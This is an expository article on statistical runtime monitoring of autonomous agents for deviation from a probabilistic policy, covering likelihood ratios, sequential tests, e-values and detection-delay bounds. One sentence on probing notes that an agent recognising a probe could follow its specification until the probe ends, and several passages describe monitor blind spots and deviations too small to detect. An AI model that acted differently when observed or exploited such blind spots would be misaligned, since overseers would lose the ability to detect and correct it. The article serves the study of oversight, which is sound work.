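# Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Agents for Deviation from a Specified Policy

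## What does it mean for an agent to depart from a probabilistic policy?

A runtime monitor reads the record of an agent's run while the agent is still working and decides whether to raise an alarm. Developers want one because they cannot test an agent in every situation before release. *S-Assess* (Wallace, 2005) points out that most non-trivial environments have an enormous and perhaps infinite number of possible states, so any set of test scenarios leaves gaps. Many monitors check fixed requirements, such as a speed limit. Monitoring is harder when the intended behaviour is itself partly random. A good poker program has to mix its moves so that opponents cannot predict them, and a language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution. The intended behaviour of such an agent is a set of probabilities, and the agent deviates when it acts with different ones. Detecting this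 is difficult mostly because a single action does not reveal the probability with which the agent chose it.

### Agents, states and policies

An agent is anything that repeatedly takes in information and chooses an action, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or the controller of an insulin pump. Its surroundings are called the environment. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and chooses again. An observation differs from the state of the environment, which is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. For the insulin pump, the state includes the patient's actual blood glucose level, while the observation is a sensor reading that may be somewhat inaccurate.

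The standard mathematical form is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. The reward function scores each transition, and the discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent cannot observe the whole state, the process is partially observable.

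A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), these probabilities depend only on the current state. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019), they can depend on the whole history of signals and actions, which covers agents that remember and learn. The specification is the written or computed statement of intended behaviour used to judge the agent. It may be a policy in exactly this form, but it need not be.

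*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) defines a monitor in a way that fits all these cases. After each step, the monitor outputs 0 or 1 based only on the history so far, and the first 1 is the alarm. A process is consistent with the model if, after every history that can occur, the probabilities of the next observation are among those the model allows. The paper states this for the states of an environment, but the theory holds for any quantity the model predicts that has finitely many possible values, so it also applies to an agent's actions.

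In practice, the history contains only what the monitor receives. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) discusses this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the centreline. A simulator provides facts about the surroundings that no instrument measures on a real runway, so a monitor has to work without them. The paper also suggests leaving out some available data, because a monitor meant to check the camera-based network may do better with the weather and the time of day than with the camera's own images. Wallace adds that a monitor outside the agent can miss errors that stay within the agent's reasoning and actions that the agent carries out unobserved.

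### Why one action rarely proves a deviation

Suppose an inspection robot patrols a plant. Its specification requires it to slow down at each junction with probability 0.9, independently each time. If it were deviating, it would do so with probability 0.7. The robot reaches a junction and does not slow down.

The failure to slow had a probability of 0.1 under the specification and 0.3 for the deviating robot. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one account of the agent than under another, is therefore 3 in favour of deviation, which is weak evidence. Suppose that one robot in a hundred deviates. Of 10,000 robots, 9,900 follow the specification, and on average 990 of them fail to slow at the next junction. Of the 100 that deviate, on average 30 fail to slow. Only about 3% of the 1,020 robots that fail to slow are therefore deviating. An operator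 who raised the alarm at every failure to slow would also eventually flag almost every robot that follows the specification, since such a robot has a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten junctions and a 99.5% chance in fifty.

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the same difficulty with a short table. One agent has a hypothesis about how another chooses among three actions, and the hypothesised probabilities change at every step. Over five steps, the second agent takes actions to which the hypothesis gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The paper notes that the first agent cannot reject its hypothesis outright, because all five actions were possible under it. The five probabilities multiply to 0.00048, but that figure is weak evidence by itself, since even the likeliest sequence had a probability of only about 0.05.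 Long records are almost always improbable under a probabilistic policy, so it is more useful to compare the figure with the sequence's probability under another policy. An agent choosing uniformly at random would produce this sequence with probability 0.0041, between eight and nine times as much. Counting how often each action occurs is a poor substitute here, because the hypothesised probabilities keep changing.

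At the fourth step the hypothesis gave one of the actions a probability of zero. Had the agent taken that action, a single observation would have been enough. Kurečka and colleagues treat this as the trivial case: if an outcome is impossible under every distribution the model admits, the monitor raises an alarm at once. (With real sensors even this case is less clear, since the reading itself may be wrong.)

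Everywhere else the monitor has to gather evidence over many steps. The likelihood ratios of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the average gain per step when the agent really is deviating is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a deviating distribution q and a specified distribution p over actions a, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · log [ q(a) / p(a) ],

where the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if the deviating agent sometimes takes an action that the specification rules out. The order of the two distributions matters. If the specification is a fair coin and the agent's coin shows heads 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.19 in natural logarithms. With the roles swapped it is about 0.22.

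For an agent that moves between states, Gauthier and colleagues compute the divergence in each state and average these values, weighting each state by how often the deviating agent visits it. A large departure in a state that the agent almost never enters therefore adds little evidence per step.

### How this differs from checking a rule

Runtime verification is an older practice in computer science. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) describes a property as a set of traces, where a trace is the sequence of events in one run. Its recurring example is a traffic light that must go from green to yellow to red and back to green. A run that goes straight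 from green to red is outside the set, so the monitor reports a violation.

Such a monitor may also be unable to reach a verdict, so Leucker and Schallhart argue for three values: true, false and inconclusive. If a rule forbids an event, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the event occurs. Until then the verdict is inconclusive, because the next observation could still break the rule. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies this to the requirement that a readback, in which the pilot repeats an instruction, follow within a fixed time. The monitor reports "not yet violated" until the time runs out and a violation after that. Some rules never get a final verdict. One example, from Fischer's *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025), is that every request must eventually receive an answer. A finite record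 can neither break this rule, since the answer may still come, nor fulfil it for good, since another request may follow. Fischer cites an earlier count in which 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of software specification patterns left the monitor permanently inconclusive.

In all these examples, the uncertainty is about the future. A probabilistic policy also leaves uncertainty about the past, because even a complete record of a run can be consistent with both an agent that follows the policy and one that deviates from it. One fast pass violates the rule "slow down at every junction". But the policy "slow down with probability 0.9" allows a fast pass, or even ten in a row, and only makes some records less probable than others. Since it permits every finite trace, a monitor that checked only whether a trace was permitted would never raise an alarm.

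Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, meet the same obstacle with a bank's lending decisions. One refused loan does not show whether the bank lends to two groups at equal rates, and the finite automata used in traditional runtime monitors cannot check such a statistical property. The paper's monitors output a range for the quantity of interest after each decision, and the range narrows as the record grows. Many papers on language-model agents use the word "policy" for a yes-or-no requirement, which is a rule in the sense used above.

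### What the monitor compares the agent with

Published monitors use different standards of comparison: the probabilities of the agent's actions, the probabilities of the state changes that the right actions would produce, or a model of normal data.

Gauthier and colleagues compare actions, a task they call compliance testing. At each step they divide the probability of the observed action under a suspected alternative policy by its probability under the specified one. The test requires a complete written policy and a record of both states and actions. They would have liked to check directly whether players in a changing game are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by acting differently, but that would require knowing the results of every action the players didn't take.

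*Agent Behavior Monitoring using Optimal Action Selection and Twin Gaussian Processes*, a 2014 conference paper by Avila and Martinez, measures departure by changes in state. They compute the best way to drive a simulated car up a hill, derive from it how position and velocity should change from one step to the next, and use a KL divergence to measure how far the observed changes are from the expected ones. The comparison itself uses no record of the actions, and it responds to anything that alters the motion, whether the cause is the agent's choices or the machine. They test it by making the simulated motion noisier and by substituting random actions for 50 samples to imitate a failed actuator.

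The remaining approach needs no statement of what the agent should do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) comes close to it. Its monitor uses recorded runs to set alarm thresholds for how much a run cycles and how few distinct states it visits. It also raises an alarm when the agent stays in one state for five or more steps. Novelty detectors, which are fitted to normal data and flag whatever differs from it, take the idea further.

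The choice of standard can change whether a monitor reports a deviation. Suppose the inspection robot's brakes wear out. Its controller still commands a slow-down at 90% of junctions, so a monitor that checks actions detects no deviation, while one that checks state changes detects that the robot's speed drops too rarely. Or suppose a fault has made the robot slow at only 70% of junctions since its first day. A detector fitted to its logs would treat 70% as normal, and might well raise an alarm after a technician corrected the fault.

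### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

A false alarm is one that the monitor raises while the agent is following the specification. A missed alarm is a deviation that the monitor never flags. The detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a deviation and the alarm. Since a monitor may run for months, even a low rate of false alarms per step can make a false alarm likely over the whole run, just as the robot in the earlier example had a 65% chance of a failure in ten junctions. Kurečka and colleagues therefore require a monitor to be anytime-valid, which means that the chance of it ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, however long the run lasts.

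False alarms, delay and missed alarms trade off because a sound agent and a deviating one can produce the same record. Whatever amount of evidence the monitor requires, some sound runs will reach it by chance and some deviating runs will fall short of it for a long time. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, and if the run ends before the monitor has enough evidence, the alarm is missed. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, one strict threshold produced no false alarms on runs of SWE-agent, a language-model system for software tasks, but caught only 11.3% of the failures.

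The sequential probability ratio test multiplies likelihood ratios until the product crosses an upper or a lower bound. *AgentAssay* (2026) restates Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem that, among all tests that keep both error rates within given limits, this one needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Changing the test's design therefore cannot reduce that average further without allowing more errors.

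The theorem concerns a choice between two exact hypotheses, such as 0.9 against 0.7, but the size of a real deviation is rarely known. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the alternative in their test of equilibrium cannot simply be "anything else", because the departure could then be arbitrarily small and the test might never reliably detect it. A robot that slows down with probability 0.899 instead of 0.9 strictly deviates from its policy, but no monitor would detect this in a reasonable time.

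### Deviation and harm

An alarm is evidence that an agent's behaviour does not fit the specification, but such behaviour need not cause damage. Leucker and Schallhart make a similar distinction for software, where a fault may or may not lead to a failure. An inspection robot that slows down at every junction, rather than with the specified probability of 0.9, deviates from its policy but is, if anything, safer.

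A robot can also cause harm without deviating from its specification. If it follows the specification perfectly, it takes one junction in ten without slowing down, and it may hit a worker who steps out at that moment. A monitor would have no deviation to detect. Wallace attributes most errors to two phases of design, writing the specification and turning it into a program. Comparing an agent's behavior with the specification can reveal only errors from the second phase. One of Wallace's examples is TacAir-Soar, a project to build simulated military pilots for training exercises. The best specification of expert flying is in the minds of expert pilots, who often struggle to explain their reasoning, and a monitor built on the written version lacks whatever they left out.

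A computed specification has the same weakness. Avila and Martinez treat driving to a parking spot as correct when it minimizes a cost function of time and control energy. If the designer forgets to include something in that function, the agent can ignore it and still match the specification exactly.

One can instead monitor for bad outcomes. For example, Torfah and colleagues require that an aircraft not be more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than ten time steps, and they train monitors to predict a breach from conditions such as rain. This requirement concerns the aircraft's position, regardless of the policy it followed.

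## How can a statistical test reject the claim that an agent follows a stated policy?

A statistical test takes as its hypothesis that the agent follows the stated policy and computes a p-value, the probability of a record at least as extreme as the agent's if the hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a chosen significance level, the test rejects the hypothesis. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy built such a test using only the probabilities that the stated policy gave to each action at each step, with no alternative policy for comparison.

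The five-step example from the previous section, in which every action taken was possible under the policy, shows what the test has to work with:

| Step | Stated probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 |

### Why counts and posteriors are not enough

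The simplest test compares how often the agent took each action with the probabilities the policy assigns. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, describes earlier agents that tested their models of another agent this way, using its actions over a recent window. In the table, the agent took actions 1, 2 and 3 in 20%, 40% and 40% of the steps, while the policy's average probabilities were 32%, 22% and 46%. With only five observations, differences this large can easily occur by chance.

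More data would not necessarily help. Suppose a policy gives an action a probability of 0.9 at odd-numbered steps and 0.1 at even-numbered steps, and an agent reverses these probabilities. Both produce the action about half the time, so their totals roughly match however long the run lasts, even though the agent's probabilities are wrong at every step.

Another approach is to list several candidate policies and compute a posterior for each, meaning its probability given the record and the assumption that one of the candidates is true. Suppose the inspection robot slows down at 70 of 100 junctions. If the only candidates are policies that slow down with probability 0.9 and 0.3, equally likely at the start, the posterior odds are about 110 million to one in favour of 0.9. Yet a robot that followed that policy would slow down at 70 or fewer junctions less than once in a million such runs. The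 posterior compares the candidates only with one another, so, as the survey notes, a model can receive all of the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

### Scoring the record

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy summarize the record with three scores, with higher scores intended to indicate a better fit. Here pₛ(a) is the probability that the policy gave action a at step s, aₛ is the action taken at that step, and t is the number of steps.

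z₁ = (1/t) Σₛ pₛ(aₛ) / maxₐ pₛ(a)

z₂ = (1/t) Σₛ [ 1 − Σₐ pₛ(a) · |pₛ(aₛ) − pₛ(a)| ]

z₃ = Σₐ min[ share of steps with action a, (1/t) Σₛ pₛ(a) ]

The first score divides the probability of each observed action by the probability of the most likely action at the same step, then averages these ratios. The second measures how much the observed action's probability differs from the probabilities of actions drawn from the policy. The third is another form of the frequency count and measures the overlap between the observed proportion of each action and the policy's average probability for it.

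For the record in the table, the five terms of z₁ are 0.17, 0.40, 0.29, 1 and 0.50, which average 0.47. An agent following the policy would score 0.81 on average, and 0.47 or lower only about once in 300 times. The record scores 0.77 on z₂, where the expected score is 0.86, and 0.82 on z₃, where the maximum possible for five actions is 0.92. The z₁ score is fairly strong evidence that the agent is not following the policy, and this evidence is largely absent from the frequency count.

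A score is consistent if no other policy has a higher expected score than the true policy on the actions the true policy generates. A consistent score is perfect if no other policy ties with the true one, and imperfect otherwise. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy doubt that a perfect score exists for the general case, so they combine several imperfect ones. They describe z₁ and z₃ as generally consistent, and z₂ as consistent when there are two actions.

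This is too generous by their own definition. A policy that chooses uniformly at random gives every action the same probability, so every record scores 1 on z₁ and z₂. A true policy that mixes its actions unevenly averages less than 1, and so scores lower than the uniform policy. The third score is consistent only in the long run. After one step, it equals the probability that the policy gave to the observed action, so a policy that gives the most likely action probability 1 has a higher expected score than the true policy.

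This flaw can make the test miss deviations. If the specification is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability and the agent always plays rock, z₁ and z₂ stay at 1 forever, and only z₃ reveals the deviation, by falling to one third. The flaw does not in itself cause false alarms, because the test compares the record only with other records sampled from the same policy.

### From a score to a p-value

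A score alone does not tell an operator where to set the threshold for rejection. The algorithm works this out by simulation while the agent runs. At each step it draws actions from the stated policy, for the situation that actually arose, and appends them to N simulated records and one reference record. It then computes the test statistic

T = (1/t) Σ_τ [ z(first τ observed actions) − z(first τ reference actions) ],

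where τ runs from 1 to t. It also computes T for each simulated record in place of the observed one. These N values show how T varies when the policy is true. With fixed weights, the reference record makes no difference to the result, since it shifts all the values equally.

The algorithm combines scores by adding up their differences with equal weights. Because the weights are fixed, this is equivalent to adding the scores themselves, so a high value on one score can offset a low value on another. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy want to avoid adding scores together because this can lose information.

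The algorithm next fits the simulated values with a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. The distribution of T approaches a normal distribution over time, but it can be heavily skewed early in a run. In one example with ten possible actions, the skew-normal curve closely matched the true distribution after ten steps, while a normal curve fitted poorly. The algorithm refits the curve less often as the record grows.

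Finally, it divides the height of the curve at the observed T by the height at its peak and uses this ratio as the p-value. An ordinary p-value is the area in the tails of the curve, which is awkward to compute for a skew-normal distribution. On a normal curve, the ratio drops below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre. The tails beyond that point contain about 0.24% of the area, so a single check at a nominal level of 0.01 is about four times as strict as it appears.

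The formula for T also gives early actions much more weight than later ones, because the first action enters every term of the sum and the latest enters only one. For z₁ and z₂, the second half of a long record carries only about 15% of the weight. T would therefore change slowly if an agent began to deviate late in a run. The published experiments do not test this case, since each hypothesis in them is right or wrong from the start.

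### Results with random behaviours

In the first experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each between two agents, and repeated this with 2, 10 and 20 available actions. Each agent followed a sequence of randomly generated probability distributions and did not react to the other. The algorithm tested the true policy in half of the runs and an unrelated random policy in the other half, at a significance level of 0.01. Accuracy was the share of time steps at which the algorithm correctly decided whether to reject the policy.

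With N = 50, accuracy was often close to 100% and usually did not fall as the number of actions grew. The main exception was z₃ used alone, which rarely rejected wrong policies. Over a long run, the average probabilities of any two random behaviours approach the same uniform distribution, so a score based on averages can no longer distinguish them. Adding z₁ or z₂ fixed this, although z₂ and z₃ together needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

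Even with N = 10 simulated records, the test averaged 90% accuracy, and increasing N from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. A full cycle took less than 10 milliseconds, so the test is fast enough to run alongside many agents.

These results mostly concern large deviations. With two actions, a correct hypothesis of this kind has an expected z₁ of about 0.89, compared with 0.75 for an unrelated one. After 100 steps, chance typically moves the average by about 0.02, so 10,000 steps are more than enough to distinguish them.

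The definition of accuracy also matters when the test is used as a monitor. An algorithm that is right at 99% of steps can wrongly reject a sound policy at 100 steps in a run of 10,000, and one wrong rejection is enough for a false alarm. Gauthier and colleagues compare the repeated use of a fixed-sample test on growing data to p-hacking, which the next section discusses.

### Agents that react to each other

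The second set of experiments used 78 matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions and receive payoffs that depend on both choices. The players came from three classes of adaptive agent: leader-follower-trigger agents, decision trees and neural networks. For each class, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran ten interactions of 10,000 steps in every game.

The algorithm usually accepted correct hypotheses but did not consistently reject wrong ones. Changing how the scores were combined did not help, because the observed actions were sometimes consistent with both the wrong hypothesis and the real policy. A decision tree chooses its action based on what the other player has done, so a particular opponent may trigger only a few of its branches. If the hypothesised tree differs from the real one only on the other branches, the two behave identically against that opponent.

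The same limit applies to any monitor that only observes the agent. Suppose the inspection robot's specification also requires it to stop whenever a worker is in the corridor, and a fault has removed this behaviour. If the monitor observes only night shifts, when the plant is empty, no amount of data will reveal the fault. The state-weighted divergence of Gauthier and colleagues gives zero weight to any state the agent never enters. When a monitor reports no deviation, this is therefore evidence only about the situations that arose while it was observing.

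### Probing the agent

If the other player's moves determine which branches appear, different moves should reveal more branches. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy repeated the games with an opponent that acted at random. Accuracy on wrong hypotheses rose significantly, especially for decision trees, but remained relatively low for neural networks.

Random moves work well only when the informative situations are easy to reach. If a branch opens after one particular ten-move sequence, with two choices at each move, a random opponent produces that sequence about once in 1,000 steps, or ten times in a run. A twenty-move sequence would come up about once in a million steps.

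A further problem with the neural networks is that two of them can be formally different and still have almost the same action probabilities. The test's hypothesis is that the two policies are exactly equal, so even a trivial difference makes it false. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) instead tests whether the opponents' strategy lies within a chosen distance of a player's belief about it. With enough samples, this keeps the rates of both false and missed rejections below the significance level. In a monitor, such a tolerance would avoid alarms over differences too small to matter.

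Other researchers design their probes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how to choose signals sent to a radar, batch by batch, so that a test is less likely to mistake a radar that does not maximize a utility function for one that does. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) change the agent's rewards instead. In a simulated grid world, an observer with imperfect sensors must identify which of five known types of agent is present. The observer offers extra rewards for actions in 20 selected states, which makes the types behave more differently. Correct identification rose from 28.73% to 57.12%, compared with 20% for guessing. The method assumes that the agent is one of the five types and responds to the new rewards as predicted. Like the posteriors discussed above, it therefore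 could not show that all five descriptions are wrong.

How much a probe reveals about an agent depends on how well the probe is designed. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reconstruct the hidden program of a game-playing agent as working code. The models could either just watch the program play or also write opponents to test it. Across four models and five games, probing improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 cases, but the gains went mainly to the stronger models. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the average distance between the reconstructed and actual actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.26 to 0.20. For GPT-5.4-mini, which often wrote opponents that did nothing, the average barely changed. The hidden programs were also easy to test in one respect, because they did not adapt or react to probing. An agent that recognized a probe could follow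 its specification until the probe ended.

Even a well-chosen probe can leave it uncertain which policy an agent follows. In an example from *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, a player cooperates as long as its opponent does. Once the opponent defects, the player switches permanently to defection with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the player's type. An opponent that always cooperates learns nothing about the type. One that defects may see the player switch immediately, which is five times as probable for the 0.5 type as for the 0.1 type. After the switch, both types always defect, so further observation adds no evidence.

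## How soon can a monitor detect a deviation while limiting false alarms?

An ordinary p-value limits false alarms only if the operator decides in advance when to compute it. A runtime monitor checks after every action and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence looks strong enough, so each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests remove this problem and let the operator calculate how long a monitor will need to detect a given deviation.

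### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the inspection robot should slow down at each junction with probability 0.9, and an operator tests for deviation after every junction. The operator computes a p-value, the probability that a robot following its specification would pass at least as many junctions without slowing as this one has, and raises an alarm if it is 0.01 or less. If the operator checked only once, at a junction chosen beforehand, the chance of a false alarm would be at most 1%. Because the operator checks after every junction, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 1.0% by the second junction, 2.1% by the tenth and 2.9% by the twentieth, and it keeps rising.

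If a monitor keeps testing at a fixed significance level, a false alarm becomes certain in a long enough run. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) discusses this problem for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. An experimenter who stops at the first p-value below the chosen level is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Even with 10,000 observations, a common size for such tests, the false positive rate can be more than double the nominal rate.

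*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates the same mistake in surveys that ask respondents to choose between two profiles. In all 1,000 simulated surveys, the profiles' attributes had no effect on the choices. A p-value was computed every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The false positive rate was far above the nominal 5% with conventional p-values, but below 5% with an anytime-valid version.

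### Wald's sequential test

The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the tester accepts the original hypothesis if the likelihood ratio falls to a lower constant A, accepts the alternative if it rises to an upper constant B, and otherwise takes another observation.

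For the robot, let the alternative be that it slows down with probability 0.7. Each fast pass multiplies the ratio by 3, as before, and each slow pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After s slow passes and f fast ones, the ratio is

Λ = (7/9)ˢ · 3ᶠ.

The constant B limits false alarms because every record on which the ratio reaches B is at least B times as probable under the alternative as under the specification. The total probability of these records under the alternative cannot exceed 1, so their total probability under the specification cannot exceed 1/B. With B = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, regardless of the run's length.

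By the same reasoning, A = 0.05 limits the chance of accepting the specification for a deviating robot to 5%. With these constants, the test would accept the specification after twelve slow passes in a row and reject it after five fast ones. But a runtime monitor cannot stop at the lower constant, because a robot that has behaved well so far may start to deviate later. It therefore stops only at the upper constant.

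### From likelihood ratios to bets

The likelihood ratio can also be read as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the specification, starting with one unit and staking everything on each action. A bet is fair if its expected payoff per unit staked is at most one under the specification. In the robot example, the payoffs are the likelihood ratios for each action, and their expected value is 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit if the robot follows its specification. If the robot slows at only 70% of junctions, the expected payoff is 1.44.

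Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call such a payoff an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one when the hypothesis is true. They note that the name is only about five years old, although statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century. E-values are more general than likelihood ratios because any fair bet qualifies, including one that isn't derived from a specific alternative policy.

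The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Ville's inequality guarantees that this works, and the proof is short. Imagine that the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α and keeps the money. Since every bet up to that point was fair, the expected wealth at any later time T is still at most 1. In every run with an alarm before T, the gambler holds at least 1/α. The expected wealth is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of such an alarm:

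1 ≥ (1/α) · P(alarm by time T).

So the probability of an alarm by time T is at most α for every T, and hence for a run of any length.

With α = 0.01, the robot's monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. The alarm always comes on a fast pass, which triples the wealth, so the wealth is then between 100 and 300. A sound robot is therefore 100 to 300 times less likely than the deviating robot to produce any given record that ends in an alarm. Since the deviating robot is certain to cause an alarm eventually, the true chance of a false alarm is between 0.33% and 1%.

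Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of models, for every valid monitor there is a valid betting monitor that raises its alarm no later on any record. The class includes every model that assigns a single set of probabilities to finitely many outcomes.

### How long detection takes

Gauthier and colleagues apply this method to agents that move between states. At each step, their compliance test multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio between a suspected policy and the specified policy π in the current state. The alarm threshold b is 1/α for one agent and n/α for n agents with one wealth process each. The higher threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm in the group below α.

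Their main result limits the average time to an alarm when the agent really does follow the suspected policy:

E[τ] ≤ (log b + C) / KL.

Here τ is the number of steps to the alarm, KL is the state-weighted divergence introduced earlier, and C is the most that a single action can change the log wealth. Log wealth rises by KL per step on average. It was below log b one step before the alarm, so it can exceed log b by at most C at the alarm. Dividing the total rise by the average rise per step gives the number of steps.

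For the robot, the divergence per junction is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154.

The logarithm of the threshold is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, so an alarm would take about 30 junctions on average if the wealth landed exactly on 100. The overshoot constant C is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which raises the bound to about 37. The true average lies between these two figures, and the standard deviation across runs is a little over 20 junctions.

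Greater protection against false alarms adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Reducing α a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only doubles the delay from 30 junctions to 60. Monitoring 20 robots instead of one, while keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1%, raises the delay from 30 junctions to about 50.

The size of the deviation affects the delay far more. The next table shows the delay at α = 0.01 for robots that slow down with different probabilities, assuming in each case that the monitor uses the correct alternative.

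| Actual probability of slowing | KL divergence per junction | Junctions to alarm, ignoring overshoot | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.154 | 30 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 0.0444 | 104 | 119 |
| 0.88 | 0.0021 | 2,190 | 2,277 |
| 0.899 | 0.0000055 | 831,000 | 833,000 |

Gauthier and colleagues derive the general pattern for an agent that follows its specified policy with probability 1 − ε and some other policy π′ with probability ε. In a single state, and for small ε, the divergence is approximately

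(ε²/2) · Σ [π′(a) − π(a)]² / π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. Halving ε therefore divides the evidence per step by four and makes detection take about four times as long.

### What the bound assumes

The bound requires the specified policy to give some probability to every action the deviating agent might take. The deviation must be present from the start and stay the same. The agent's movement between states must also settle into a stable long-run distribution, and its starting state must be drawn from that distribution. If it is drawn differently, Gauthier and colleagues expect an additional delay while the agent approaches the long-run distribution.

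These conditions are not quite enough, because the proof also assumes that the next state's probability always equals its long-run share, whatever has happened so far. This holds when states are drawn independently, but in most environments the next state depends on the present one. Suppose the plant has two wings and the robot deviates only in the east wing. It spends half its time in each wing but switches only once every 1,000 junctions on average. The state-weighted divergence is half of 0.154, so the formula gives a bound of about 74 junctions. But half of all runs begin in the west wing, where the robot shows no deviation for an average of 1,000 junctions, so the true average delay is more than 500 junctions.

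The problem does not arise when the divergence is the same in every state, as in the simple robot example. For agents that stay in one situation for a long time, the formula is better read as the long-run rate at which evidence accumulates than as a firm limit on the delay.

### Tests in grid soccer and predator–prey games

Gauthier and colleagues check the inverse-square pattern in a small soccer game on a 5 × 4 grid. An attacker tries to carry a ball to the goal while a defender tries to steal it. The defender's moves fail a quarter of the time. To specify the attacker's policy, the researchers compute an equilibrium policy and mix it with 5% random play so that no action has zero probability.

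The deviating attacker has a timid alternative policy, which takes 90% of the probability of moving towards the goal and divides it equally between retreating and waiting. The attacker uses this policy with weight ε, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. For each value of ε, the researchers run 150 trials with an alarm threshold of 20, which corresponds to α = 0.05. The average detection time closely follows the predicted 1/ε² curve.

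This confirms how the delay changes with ε but does not test the bound's absolute size, because the researchers set the height of the theoretical curve to match the result at ε = 0.5. The monitor also knew the timid policy and the exact value of ε, an advantage few real monitors would have.

In the predator–prey game, three predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The specification is a random walk in which each of five actions has probability 0.2, and one suspect predator mixes it with a policy of chasing the prey. The monitor is not given ε, so it averages its wealth over five candidate values from 0.1 to 0.9. Detection times again follow the inverse-square pattern.

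The evidence can rise and fall sharply during a run. In one sample run, the suspect gives the chasing policy a weight of 0.6, and the wealth passes 9 after four moves. The suspect then stays in place, and the wealth falls to 4.3. Three moves to the right raise the wealth to 30.2, which triggers the alarm, but the next move lowers it to 8.4. The alarm remains valid after this fall because Ville's inequality limits the chance that a sound agent's wealth ever reaches the threshold.

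### When the deviation is unknown

A monitor that bets on the wrong alternative gains wealth more slowly or loses it. If the real behaviour is q, the specification is p and the monitor's alternative is r, the average growth of log wealth per step is KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r). The second term is the growth lost by betting on r instead of q.

The monitor that bets on a slowing probability of 0.7 tends to gain wealth if the robot slows at fewer than about 81% of junctions. If the robot slows at 85% of them, it is still deviating, but the monitor tends to lose wealth and will probably never raise an alarm. The monitor also cannot detect a robot that slows at every junction, because each slow pass reduces the monitor's wealth.

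The solution that Gauthier and colleagues use is to divide the starting wealth among several gamblers, each with a different alternative, and to add up what they hold. The total is still fair under the specification, so the limit on false alarms remains. If the true deviation is on the list and its gambler received a share w of the starting wealth, that gambler alone will trigger the alarm once it has multiplied its share by b/w. The bound becomes

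E[τ] ≤ (log b + log(1/w) + C) / KL.

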